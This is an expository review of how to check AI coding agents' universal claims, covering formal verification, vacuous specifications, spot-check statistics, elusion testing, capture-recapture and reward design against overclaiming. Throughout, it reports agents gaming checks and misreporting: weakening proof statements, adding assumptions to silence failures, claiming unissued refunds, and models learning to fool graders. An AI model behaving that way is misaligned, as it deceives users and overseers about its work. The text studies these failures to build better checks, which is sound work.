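Benchmarks differ in how much the agent has to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models specifications and asked for both code and proof. *P³* (2026) did the same with newer models. Other tasks supply the code, and the agent writes only a missing proof. *SeVerus* (2026) cites a result on 849 such tasks from Verus projects, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 from Lean projects. Ye and colleagues asked agents to write all the code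 and proofs in a repository.

| Source | What the agent writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof, mostly for one function | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean (best model for each) |
| *P³* | Code and proof for one function in Lean | 74.6% and 48.1% on two benchmarks (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *SeVerus* | A proof in an existing Verus project | 93.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
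| Lwin | A proof in an existing Lean project | 93% to 100% (Claude Code and Codex) |
| Ye and colleagues | All code and proofs for a Lean repository | 27 of 43 repositories (GPT-5.5) |

Progress has been fast. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best single model in the 2025 study solved 15.3 percent. In a later study with a different set-up, Opus 4.7 solved 68.8 percent without the planning method from *P³* and 74.6 percent with it.

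Whole repositories are harder to verify because one unproved specification leaves the job incomplete. In *Vero*, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but finished only 63 percent of the repositories. Agents had the highest failure rate, 47.1 percent, on specifications that require an output to account for all relevant inputs. These specifications are the closest formal counterpart to "every occurrence fixed". A failed attempt doesn't refute the claim, because the code may be right even if the agent ran out of time to prove it. Agents had 90 minutes per repository, and newer models are now available.

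Some accepted proofs also rest on unproved statements. In Lean, the word `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, and a new proof can use an older result that has such a gap. When Lwin allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, the success rates fell from 93–100 percent to 82–89 percent.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A high acceptance rate from a verifier doesn't by itself show that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its answers to a set of small programming problems, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that they terminate, but not that they give the right answers. The example in the prompt also lacked a postcondition and instead listed expected results in a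 form that Dafny checks only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8 percent failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faulty tests or the translation from Dafny into Rust could also be responsible. The paper gives an example of a weak specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification is named `MaxCorrect` but accepts any result that is zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` passes.

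People write faulty specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 human-written specifications, and found 80 that were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P then Q". Three agents nevertheless proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications. CLEVER also asks agents to prove that their own specification is equivalent to the official one. Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

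An agent can also weaken the statement it has to prove. Lwin describes how redefining "is the greatest element" as "is an element" makes a theorem much easier to prove without changing its text. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations by adding an assumption and still reported success. To prevent this, *GenDB-V* makes the specification files read-only, and its checker rejects submissions that skip proof steps.

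### Does proof only move the claim?

A sceptic can object that proof only moves the universal claim elsewhere. The proof establishes that the code meets the specification, but the developer also needs the specification to cover "everything we care about", which is as undefined as "all edge cases". *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls this problem the "intent-specification gap". A verifier can't close the gap because it checks the code only against the specification. In the benchmark from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), all 182 Dafny programs with a mismatch between the request and the specification still passed verification.

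The usual reply is that a specification is shorter than the code and a person can review it. This works well when a simple requirement has a complicated solution. For example, one of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two binary numbers, and a single line requires the result to equal their sum, no matter how the code carries digits. But the repositories in *Vero* have an average of 63 specifications each, while GPT-5.5's code had a median length of 65 lines. Reading those specifications instead of the code might save a reviewer little effort, though the reviewer can still skip the proofs, which had a median length of more than 1,000 lines.

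Reviewers also make mistakes, as the errors in CLEVER show. When Amster and colleagues showed a model a request and a Dafny specification together, it wrongly rejected 20 percent of the matching pairs and missed a quarter of the mismatches in which the error was in the request. When another model, which had not seen the request, first translated the specification into plain English, the reviewing model's average accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs rose from 84.0 to 93.1 percent. In a related comparison, stronger models benefited less from the translation.

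Reviewers can test a specification as well as read it. *VeriContest* (2026) calls a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect program does. Checking whether a specification allows known wrong answers can reveal that it is incomplete. For example, `MaxCorrect` is incomplete because it allows the answer 0 for `[5, 3, 7]`.

The objection is right that a universal claim remains unproved, but that claim is narrower than the original one. With a proof, the developer can concentrate on the requirements and the proof's assumptions instead of also searching all the code for faults. A reviewed specification also stays useful after the code changes, because the agent can rerun the verifier against it.

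### What a proof still assumes

A proof about a program depends on several things that it doesn't cover:

- **The checker.** Philipp found defects that made several solvers, including Z3, wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". Lean reduces this risk by keeping its kernel small, and slides from Lean (2026) list independently written kernels that can recheck a proof.
- **The compiler.** For one text operation, Lean's compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that trusts compiled code. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms reveals when a proof does this.
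- **The environment.** The proof usually takes for granted that the operating system and hardware work correctly and that the program doesn't run out of memory.
- **Unverified code.** Libraries may not behave as the specification assumes, and unverified callers may pass inputs that it rules out.

An AI-built version of zlib, a widely used compression library, shows how much a proof can achieve within these limits. Ten agents wrote it in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent, which didn't know the code was verified, tried to break it with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the part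 that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file labelled as containing exabytes of data.

An agent can list such limits. In Philipp's system, every verified program comes with a list of the assumptions, input readers and other components that it still relies on without proof. A separate tool searches the code for steps that bypass the proof and reports an error if any are missing from the list.

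## Spot checks and independent searches for counterexamples

Developers rarely prove a claim in a work report or check every case it covers. More often, they open a few of the changed files, find no problems and accept the rest. This is a spot check, an inspection of some members of a domain, chosen at random or by judgment. Its value depends on how many members the developer inspects and on the list they come from.

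### The chance of missing every bad case

Suppose a list has N items, of which m are bad, and a developer checks k different items chosen at random. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

1. There are C(N, k) possible samples, all equally likely.
2. A sample misses every bad item if all k of its items come from the N − m good ones. There are C(N − m, k) such samples.
3. The chance of missing every bad item is therefore C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

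After the agent's edit, the `load_config` project has 15 call sites, and four of them are wrong. A developer who checks five at random will miss all four errors about 15 percent of the time, because only good call sites appear in C(11, 5) = 462 of the C(15, 5) = 3,003 possible samples.

| Call sites checked, out of 15 | Chance of missing all, if 4 are wrong | Chance of missing it, if 1 is wrong |
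|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 93% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |
| 5 | 15% | 67% |
| 8 | 3% | 47% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

If only one of N items is bad, a random check of k items has a 1 − k/N chance of missing it. A developer who wants a 95 percent chance of catching it has to check at least 95 percent of the list, however long the list is. Spot checks are therefore much better at testing "most callers updated" than "all callers updated".

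Five clean checks are good evidence that fewer than six of the 15 sites are wrong, because with six wrong, the sample would come out clean only 4 percent of the time. With five wrong, that rises to 8 percent, so a third of the list could still be wrong. On long lists, the bound is close to the rule of three for random inputs.

The formula doesn't apply if the developer picks the items by judgment. A developer who goes straight to the unusual call sites may do better than random sampling, and one who opens the first few files in the diff may do worse.

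### Sampling from the agent's own list

The 15 percent figure applies only if the developer has a list of all 15 call sites. Usually the list comes from the agent, and here it contains only the 11 calls that the agent repaired. Those are all correct, so the developer misses the four errors even after checking all 11. Sampling from a list tests whether its members have the property, not whether the list is complete.

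*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is a first-hand account of this mistake. An agent gathered the bookmarks from a folder of personal notes into one table and deleted 474 files. The user read the agent's thorough report, counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes. The user found no discrepancies in any of these checks.

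Later that night, a separately written program extracted the web addresses again and found 196 more. The first program had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained others. The eight checked rows came from notes with a single link, which the first program handled correctly. Checking more rows would not have helped much, because every row could be accurate while addresses were missing from the table. The user recovered the missing addresses from the version history.

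Sampling the notes would have been a better test. If the 723 rows came from 723 notes, a random sample of eight notes would have had about a two-in-three chance of including at least one with several links. The user would then have had to check the table for every address in those eight notes.

Comparing totals isn't enough either. In a small exercise from the same account, a faulty program replaces one address with a wrong one. The numbers of rows, distinct addresses and notes kept don't change, so only comparing each address with its source exposes the error.

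A whole job can also be missing from the list. On the same night, the user had eight agents each convert a different repository. All eight finished their conversions and reported success, but none updated the shared record of the work. Checking each conversion would not have revealed this, because updating the record wasn't part of any of them.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have the same problem on a larger scale. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often after a keyword search of hundreds of thousands of emails. However carefully lawyers review the results, they can't see what the keywords missed, so they run an elusion test. They read a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search did not return or that reviewers rejected. The share of relevant documents in this sample is the elusion rate. Multiplying it by the size of the null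 set gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search and review missed.

A court appointed Favro to settle disputes over emails in a patent case between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) reports that Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. Samples of about this size are customary because 2,399 documents are enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that it contained about 530 relevant ones. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000.

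O2COOL then proposed another search, which combined product terms with two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89 percent of the time, and finding 28 is compatible with an estimate of 530. The sample was a reasonable way to estimate how many relevant documents were missing, though a search that followed a lead was a better way to find them.

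A court may accept an elusion rate of 0.08 percent because the law requires only a reasonable search, but a claim that every occurrence was fixed is false if even one was missed.

Developers can run an elusion test on code by reading a random sample of the lines that the agent's search did not return. Suppose the `load_config` project has 20,000 such lines, including those in the generated file. A sample of 2,400 lines would miss all four broken calls about 60 percent of the time, and the developer would also have to recognise `lc(path)` as a call. The test works better when omissions are common, as they were in the bookmark notes, or when the developer can first narrow the set of lines to sample from, for example to files that mention `settings`.

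The result also depends on which documents count as the discard pile. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 experiment by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave. Twenty-four people reviewed a collection of 45,004 documents, using software that learned from their decisions and chose what they read next. A sample of the documents the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the usual calculation put their recall at 100 percent. An expert who didn't know how the team had classified the documents then read 1,000 drawn from the whole collection, and recall estimated from that sample was 64 percent.

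The first sample missed the problem because the pile that the lawyers sampled no longer contained the relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly marked irrelevant. The 64 percent figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way because the expert found only 73 relevant documents. The expert also changed his mind about ten documents he had first marked irrelevant, after seeing an AI system's reasons for including them.

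*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, recommends sampling the accepted, rejected and unread documents separately. In its invented example, estimated recall falls from 76 to 37 percent once the sample includes reviewers' mistakes. The article also reports that courts in two large American cases have required samples of all three groups.

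An agent's search leaves three groups: matches the agent changed, matches it saw and left alone, and lines it never saw. If the agent read the `map` line and decided it wasn't a call, that line would be in the second group, and a developer who samples only unseen lines would miss it.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

A second list, made by a different method, can also help estimate how many items the first is missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks. For code, suppose search A finds 40 callers of a function, search B finds 30, and 24 callers are on both lists.

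1. B found 24 of A's 40 callers, or 60 percent.
2. If B is just as likely to find a caller that A missed as one that A found, B found about 60 percent of all callers.
3. B found 30 callers, so the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50.
4. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different callers, so both searches missed about four.

The estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the size of the overlap. Step 2 assumes that the two searches are independent, which is often false in code. In the `load_config` project, the text search found 11 call sites, and the static analysis found the same 11 and two more. Both missed the `getattr` line and the call in the generated file, but the estimate is 11 × 13 / 11 = 13, which suggests that nothing is missing. Whenever one list contains all of the other, the estimate equals the length of the longer list.

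The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases, because they overlap too much, and too high if each specialises in different cases, because they overlap too little. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells a static analysis tool, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the SQL injection flaws that the company's tool had flagged, but only 8 percent of the flaws involving resource limits. Searches that differ this much are worth combining because together they find more, but their overlap is a poor basis for an estimate.

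Running the same agent repeatedly can't show that it has found every bug. According to *PROBE* (2026), repeated runs of one agent report partly different bugs, but everything the agent could report would still include false alarms and miss some real bugs. The overlap between runs can help estimate how much the agent would eventually report, but it can't reveal bugs the agent would never report.

False matches distort the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the very large computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers were pruning the proof and needed to know which parts nothing else used. For 1,000 randomly chosen files, the paper compared a simple text search with the uses recorded in the compiled code. The compiled code contained 74,660 uses of definitions from other files.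 Of the 14,704 uses the text search proposed, 18 percent were false.

Capture-recapture then overestimated the total by 22 percent, because false matches lengthened one list without adding to the overlap. The 95 percent interval, 90,654 to 91,930, was narrow but far above the true number. The size of this error follows from the share of false matches, because the compiled record served both as one of the lists and as the correct answer. Takamatsu and colleagues also point out that some uses arise only during compilation and never appear in the source text. Text searches cannot find these uses, so comparing their results cannot show how many there are.

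More elaborate versions of the method relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists some that allow for bugs that are harder to find or testers who are more skilled. Adding searchers also helps. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate of the number of defects in a document.

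The method can work well when the lists come from suitably different sources. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied it to agents' actions using three lists: two kinds of log, which lost entries when the software that collected them crashed and restarted, and a record drawn from the final state of the environment. The 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 90 percent. With only the two kinds of log, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

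Small violations of the assumptions can also make the estimate unreliable. In one simulation, Theodoro raised the loss of log entries by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in only 19 percent of trials, although it was barely wider than before. A reader could have judged the estimate's reliability only by examining how the logs worked.

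Readers should also check that the agent made the calculation at all. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent instructed to estimate the number of unique documents in several sources by capture-recapture. The agent named the method in its work but instead scaled up from a small sample. It had already downloaded the document fingerprints it needed to measure the overlap, but never used them. A report that relies on capture-recapture should therefore give the size of each list and of the overlap.

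### Six agents looking for a counterexample

A developer can also skip the estimate and have other agents look for a counterexample. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this. Each of its 20 tasks is to move a whole open-source project to a different technology without changing what the project does. Seven tasks change the programming language, for example from C to Rust, seven change the framework that organises the code, three change the platform it runs on, and three change the build tools. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per task. The researchers tested eight models at various effort settings, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

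Anyone who reports that such a migration is finished makes two universal claims: that nothing of the old technology remains, and that the new version always behaves like the original. Hong and colleagues test these claims in three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads both versions and answers questions about the new one, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides. A single failed question rejects the run.
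2. **Behavioural tests.** The researchers ran the original programs and recorded their results, which gave 130,118 fixed checks across the 20 tasks. A run has to pass every check for its task.
3. **Agentic verification.** Six other agents receive both versions and have an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five explore an assigned area, and the sixth can look anywhere the rules allow. To reject the migration, an agent has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the failure has to recur three times.

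| Stage | Runs that entered | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Migration audit | 520 | 340 |
| Behavioural tests | 340 | 88 |
| Agentic verification | 88 | 28 |

The audit is necessary because an agent could pass every behavioural test by handing the project back unchanged. In 30 runs, the agent's version passed all the fixed checks but failed the audit. Some audit decisions are debatable. For example, Opus 5's Rust version of cmark, a program that processes formatted text, passed all 4,184 checks but failed the audit because it copied the structure and manual memory handling of the C code. Two researchers from outside the project judged 156 runs themselves and agreed with the audit on 140. The audit was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

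Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the fixed checks, but only 26 percent passed them all. Across the benchmark, 18 runs failed exactly one check. On one website project, four models each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one. Their versions gave the home page a web address in a different format, which would break existing bookmarks and shared links.

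The six verifiers then found counterexamples for 60 of the 88 runs with perfect scores, in a median time of 17 minutes. One counterexample came from ChartMuseum, a server that accepts uploaded files. An extra space in the description of an upload made the new version send the request to a different part of the program. The benchmark's developers had not known about this detail when they wrote the checks. In another case, the original version of a library recognised a date and time written with a decimal comma, but the new version treated it as ordinary text.

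Of the 520 runs, 28 (5.4 percent) passed all three stages, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no run that passed. These figures are for large, difficult jobs and the models available at the time. Stronger models have since come out.

### How much six failed searches prove

A counterexample refutes a universal claim conclusively because anyone can run it, which would also make it useful as a reward in training. A search that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the claim has not been refuted so far. How much confidence that justifies depends on who searched.

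In SWE Refactor Bench, the choice of model mattered most. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 found counterexamples for 55.7 and 53.4 percent of the 88 migrations, while the other four found them for between 21.6 and 26.1 percent. Without the two Opus verifiers, 46 migrations would have passed instead of 28, including 18 with demonstrable faults. The weaker verifiers were still useful, since between them they found counterexamples for four migrations that every other verifier had missed.

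The number of searches can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose six verifiers each have a 50 percent chance of finding a fault in a migration. They all miss it 1.6 percent of the time if their searches are independent, but half the time if they all look in the same places, because the six searches are then in effect one.

The benchmark's results suggest that the searches overlapped considerably. If the searches had been independent and all 88 migrations equally easy to break, the reported success rates imply that about six would have survived, but 28 did. Many of these may have had no difference that an agent could find in an hour, or the verifiers may have missed the same differences. The results can't separate these explanations, just as two lists of callers can't reveal a caller that neither search could find.

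Hong and colleagues tested whether verifiers share blind spots with models from their own family. Verifiers broke 33.9 percent of migrations by models from their own family and 34.3 percent of the others. The Opus verifiers broke a smaller share of migrations by Opus (40.8 percent) than by other models (65.0 percent). But the other verifiers also broke a smaller share of Opus's migrations (17.1 percent, against 29.1 percent), probably because those migrations were better. This comparison can't detect a blind spot that all the models share.

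A verifier can also miss things because of the material it receives. If it starts from the agent's list of 11 call sites, it will probably confirm all 11 and miss the other four, whichever company made the model. Sion and April's experiment suggested that starting fresh from the specification matters more than using a different company's model. A separately written program likewise revealed the missing bookmarks.

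The verifiers in SWE Refactor Bench could also check against the original program, which shows the right behaviour for almost any input they think of. In an ordinary task, the verifier has only the developer's request. The benchmark's rules also put some differences outside the search. For cmark, they excluded eleven areas, including how the program arranges its data internally and anything the original also got wrong, so a search that finds no counterexample is no evidence about those areas.

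To test the claim that all callers of `load_config` were updated, a verifier could use the function's new signature and the whole project folder, without seeing the agent's report, and try to make the program fail because of a missing argument. One such failure would refute the claim. If the verifier finds none, the agent can report which model searched, what material it had and how long it searched.

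## Rewarding agents for claims their evidence supports

A check that can refute a false report can also help train agents not to write one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to behave more as it did in the high-scoring attempts. Smyth and colleagues point out that an attempt often gets a single reward at the end rather than a score for each step. Suppose an agent repairs only 11 of the callers of `load_config`, passes the tests and reports "all callers updated". If the reward depends only on the tests, training reinforces the false claim along with the repairs.

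### Scoring a universal claim

To reward accurate reports, a grader has to score the claims in them. For "all callers updated", it could work as follows:

1. The grader picks out the universal claims in the report, including those like "Done" that contain no word such as "all".
2. It fixes the domain and the property from the developer's request, not from the agent's search results, which would let the agent narrow the claim silently.
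3. It chooses a check that suits the domain. A list of files is easy to go through one by one, but call sites may need several kinds of search, a rebuild, or other agents looking for a counterexample.
4. It returns a verdict: refuted, established, or not refuted so far.

In training, whoever builds the task can plant the 15 call sites and give the grader the complete list, which developers lack when they review real work. The grader can then determine whether the claim is true. If the list was made before the run, the agent also gains nothing by deleting failing tests or awkward callers.

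A claim can be true and still go beyond the agent's evidence, so the grader has to compare it with the record of what the agent did as well as check whether it is true. Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting.

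### Wording a scoped claim

A scoped version of "all callers updated" gives the query, the count and what the agent did not search:

> I ran `rg --no-config -F "load_config("` in the project's root folder. It returned 12 lines: the definition and 11 calls. I added the second argument to all 11 calls. The search skipped ignored and hidden files, and it can't find import aliases, uses of the function as a value, or names built at run time.

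A grader can check each part separately:

| Part of the claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The query | Find the command in the record of tool calls |
| The count | Rerun the command on the original version of the project |
| "All 11 calls" | Compare the 11 lines with the diff |
| What the search missed | See whether every broken call falls under one of the listed gaps |

An agent that does more work can claim more. After checking the aliases, function values, constructed names and ignored files, it could report 15 updated call sites and list only more obscure possibilities as unchecked.

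The same approach works for claims about behaviour. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent report the mock-client result and add that startup in the real program still needs checking.

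### When overclaiming pays

Whether a reward encourages scoped claims depends partly on how often the grader catches false universal ones. The model below is invented for illustration and greatly simplifies training.

Suppose an agent has made a partial check and can report either a scoped claim or a universal one. It receives a reward of s for the scoped claim. For the universal claim, it receives 1, or −c if the grader refutes the claim. The universal claim is true with probability q. If it is false, the grader refutes it with probability d.

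| Outcome of a universal claim | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True | q | 1 |
| False, and the grader misses it | (1 − q)(1 − d) | 1 |
| False, and the grader catches it | (1 − q)d | −c |

Getting caught lowers the agent's reward by 1 + c compared with the other outcomes, so the average reward for a universal claim is 1 − (1 + c)(1 − q)d. The agent gains by overclaiming when this average is greater than s, that is, when d is less than (1 − s) / ((1 + c)(1 − q)).

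With s = 0.7, c = 1 and q = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so the agent does better by overclaiming if the grader catches fewer than 37.5 percent of false claims. Suppose one of the 15 call sites is wrong. A grader that checks five at random from the complete list catches the error 33 percent of the time, which is below the threshold. A grader that checks six catches it 40 percent of the time, which is above it. A grader that samples only from the agent's own list of 11 repaired calls never catches it.

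The threshold changes sharply with the other numbers:

| Chance that the claim is true (q) | Penalty (c) | Share of false claims the grader must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | Impossible: overclaiming always pays |

In the last row, a universal claim earns an average reward of 0.8 even if the grader catches every false one. An agent can therefore gain by guessing, even though one in ten of its claims is false. A larger penalty for false claims reduces that gain, but honest agents then lose more when the grader mistakenly marks a true claim as false.

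Another remedy is to withhold the full reward from claims that the grader merely failed to refute. Suppose a universal claim earns 1 only if the agent's record establishes it, and 0.5 if the verdict is "not refuted so far". Without that evidence, a universal claim earns at most 0.5 however many false claims the grader misses, which is less than the 0.7 for a scoped claim. The agent still has a reason to finish the check, because that raises its reward from 0.7 to 1. But the grader now has to judge evidence reliably.

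### An experiment with a similar reward

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models with a reward much like this one. In their coding task, a model sees a Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY. CORRECT is a universal claim about every input, and it earns b without any check. BUGGY earns r if the model also supplies a working counterexample, and otherwise nothing. For example, one faulty function uses n − 2 instead of n − 1 to calculate a term of an arithmetic progression. The call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` is a counterexample because it returns 7 instead of 9.

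When a program is faulty, answering CORRECT is a bluff, but it always receives the reward b because the answer is not checked. An honest attempt at a counterexample receives the reward r only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, the honest attempt has the higher average reward when pr is greater than b. One of the coding models started with p = 0.735, so r would have to be about 1.36 times b for the two average rewards to be equal.

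The researchers tested rewards above and below this threshold in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict at most 20 percent of the time. No run above the threshold collapsed, and some runs below it recovered because the model got better at producing valid evidence before it stopped trying. For comparison, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All nine of these runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real check did not. A check that responds to the quality of the evidence can thus teach the model to produce better evidence.

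Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. When pr was twice b, two coding models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they did so only 45 and 52 percent of the time, down from 80 and 74 percent. After 30 steps of training only on faulty programs, one model called every correct program buggy. Agents trained to report gaps probably also need training tasks with no gaps to report. These models gave single verdicts on short problems, so the exact ratios may not carry over to agents that write long reports.

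### Graders that judge by wording

Many developers use a language model to read an agent's report and judge whether the agent succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested such judges on customer service agents, whose results software can check in a database. In nearly half of the failed runs on airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by reporting a refund it never issued.

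The judges were poor at spotting these cases. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of several prompts, even when given the full task specification. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended by admitting failure. If a developer trained an agent with such a judge, the agent would get more reward for hiding a failure than for admitting it.

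The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. A simple classifier based on word statistics reached 0.83, but using it as a reward would also be risky. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their answers in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases, and an agent could learn to write this way during training. Advani recommends checking the state of the environment directly when much depends on the answer.

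### Graders that compare the report with the record

A grader can do better by comparing each claim with what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that receives a report and the record of the work that preceded it. It uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to extract the checkable claims and compare them with the record, then gives a reason and an excerpt for each judgment. The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

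| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down a page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the plain request did not.

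FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent ran `npm install`, which normally creates `package-lock.json`, and reported that it had generated the file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent never looked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted the inference. Frequent flags like this would teach agents to run pointless checks or leave out reasonable conclusions.

Both recall figures are well above the illustrative model's threshold of 37.5 percent, but they come from reports by agents that were not trying to evade the detector. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite an AI system that simulated software environments and learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a model judge but not its accuracy.

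The record also has to be trustworthy. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes training tasks in which a separate program signs every command as it runs, producing a record the agent can't alter. In one task, the agent writes a small library and reports the outcome of its last test run. A correct library passes 16 of the 17 tests the agent can see. The remaining test contradicts the written rules, so an honest report has to say that the run failed. The grader compares the report with the signed record of the last run on the final code. If there was no such run, the reward is zero even when the code is right.

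Even with a trustworthy record, the grader still needs a complete list or its own search to refute "all callers updated".

### Training agents to admit failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn to trick fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. Its main example is o3, an earlier model that sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not.

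To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access the model lacked, and others were too large to finish. In a test with such obstacles, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 17 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for o3. When a web browsing tool was broken, the rates were 11 percent for GPT-5 and 61 percent for o3. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. The tests also resemble the training tasks.

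The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after this training, still overclaimed when no error message revealed that their work was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues note that these models misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports some progress in ordinary chats. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, the new replies misrepresented completed work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5's did. In coding, OpenAI still observed the model overclaiming success. In one case, a script inserted the expected answer to an equation, and the model wrote in a research draft that the equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue.

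OpenAI researchers have also tried separating the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

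They argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Trying to fool the grader therefore earns more reward on average. But after cheating, the model can point to exactly what it did. If the judge accepts this confession more than half the time, confessing earns more on average than another trick that works half the time.

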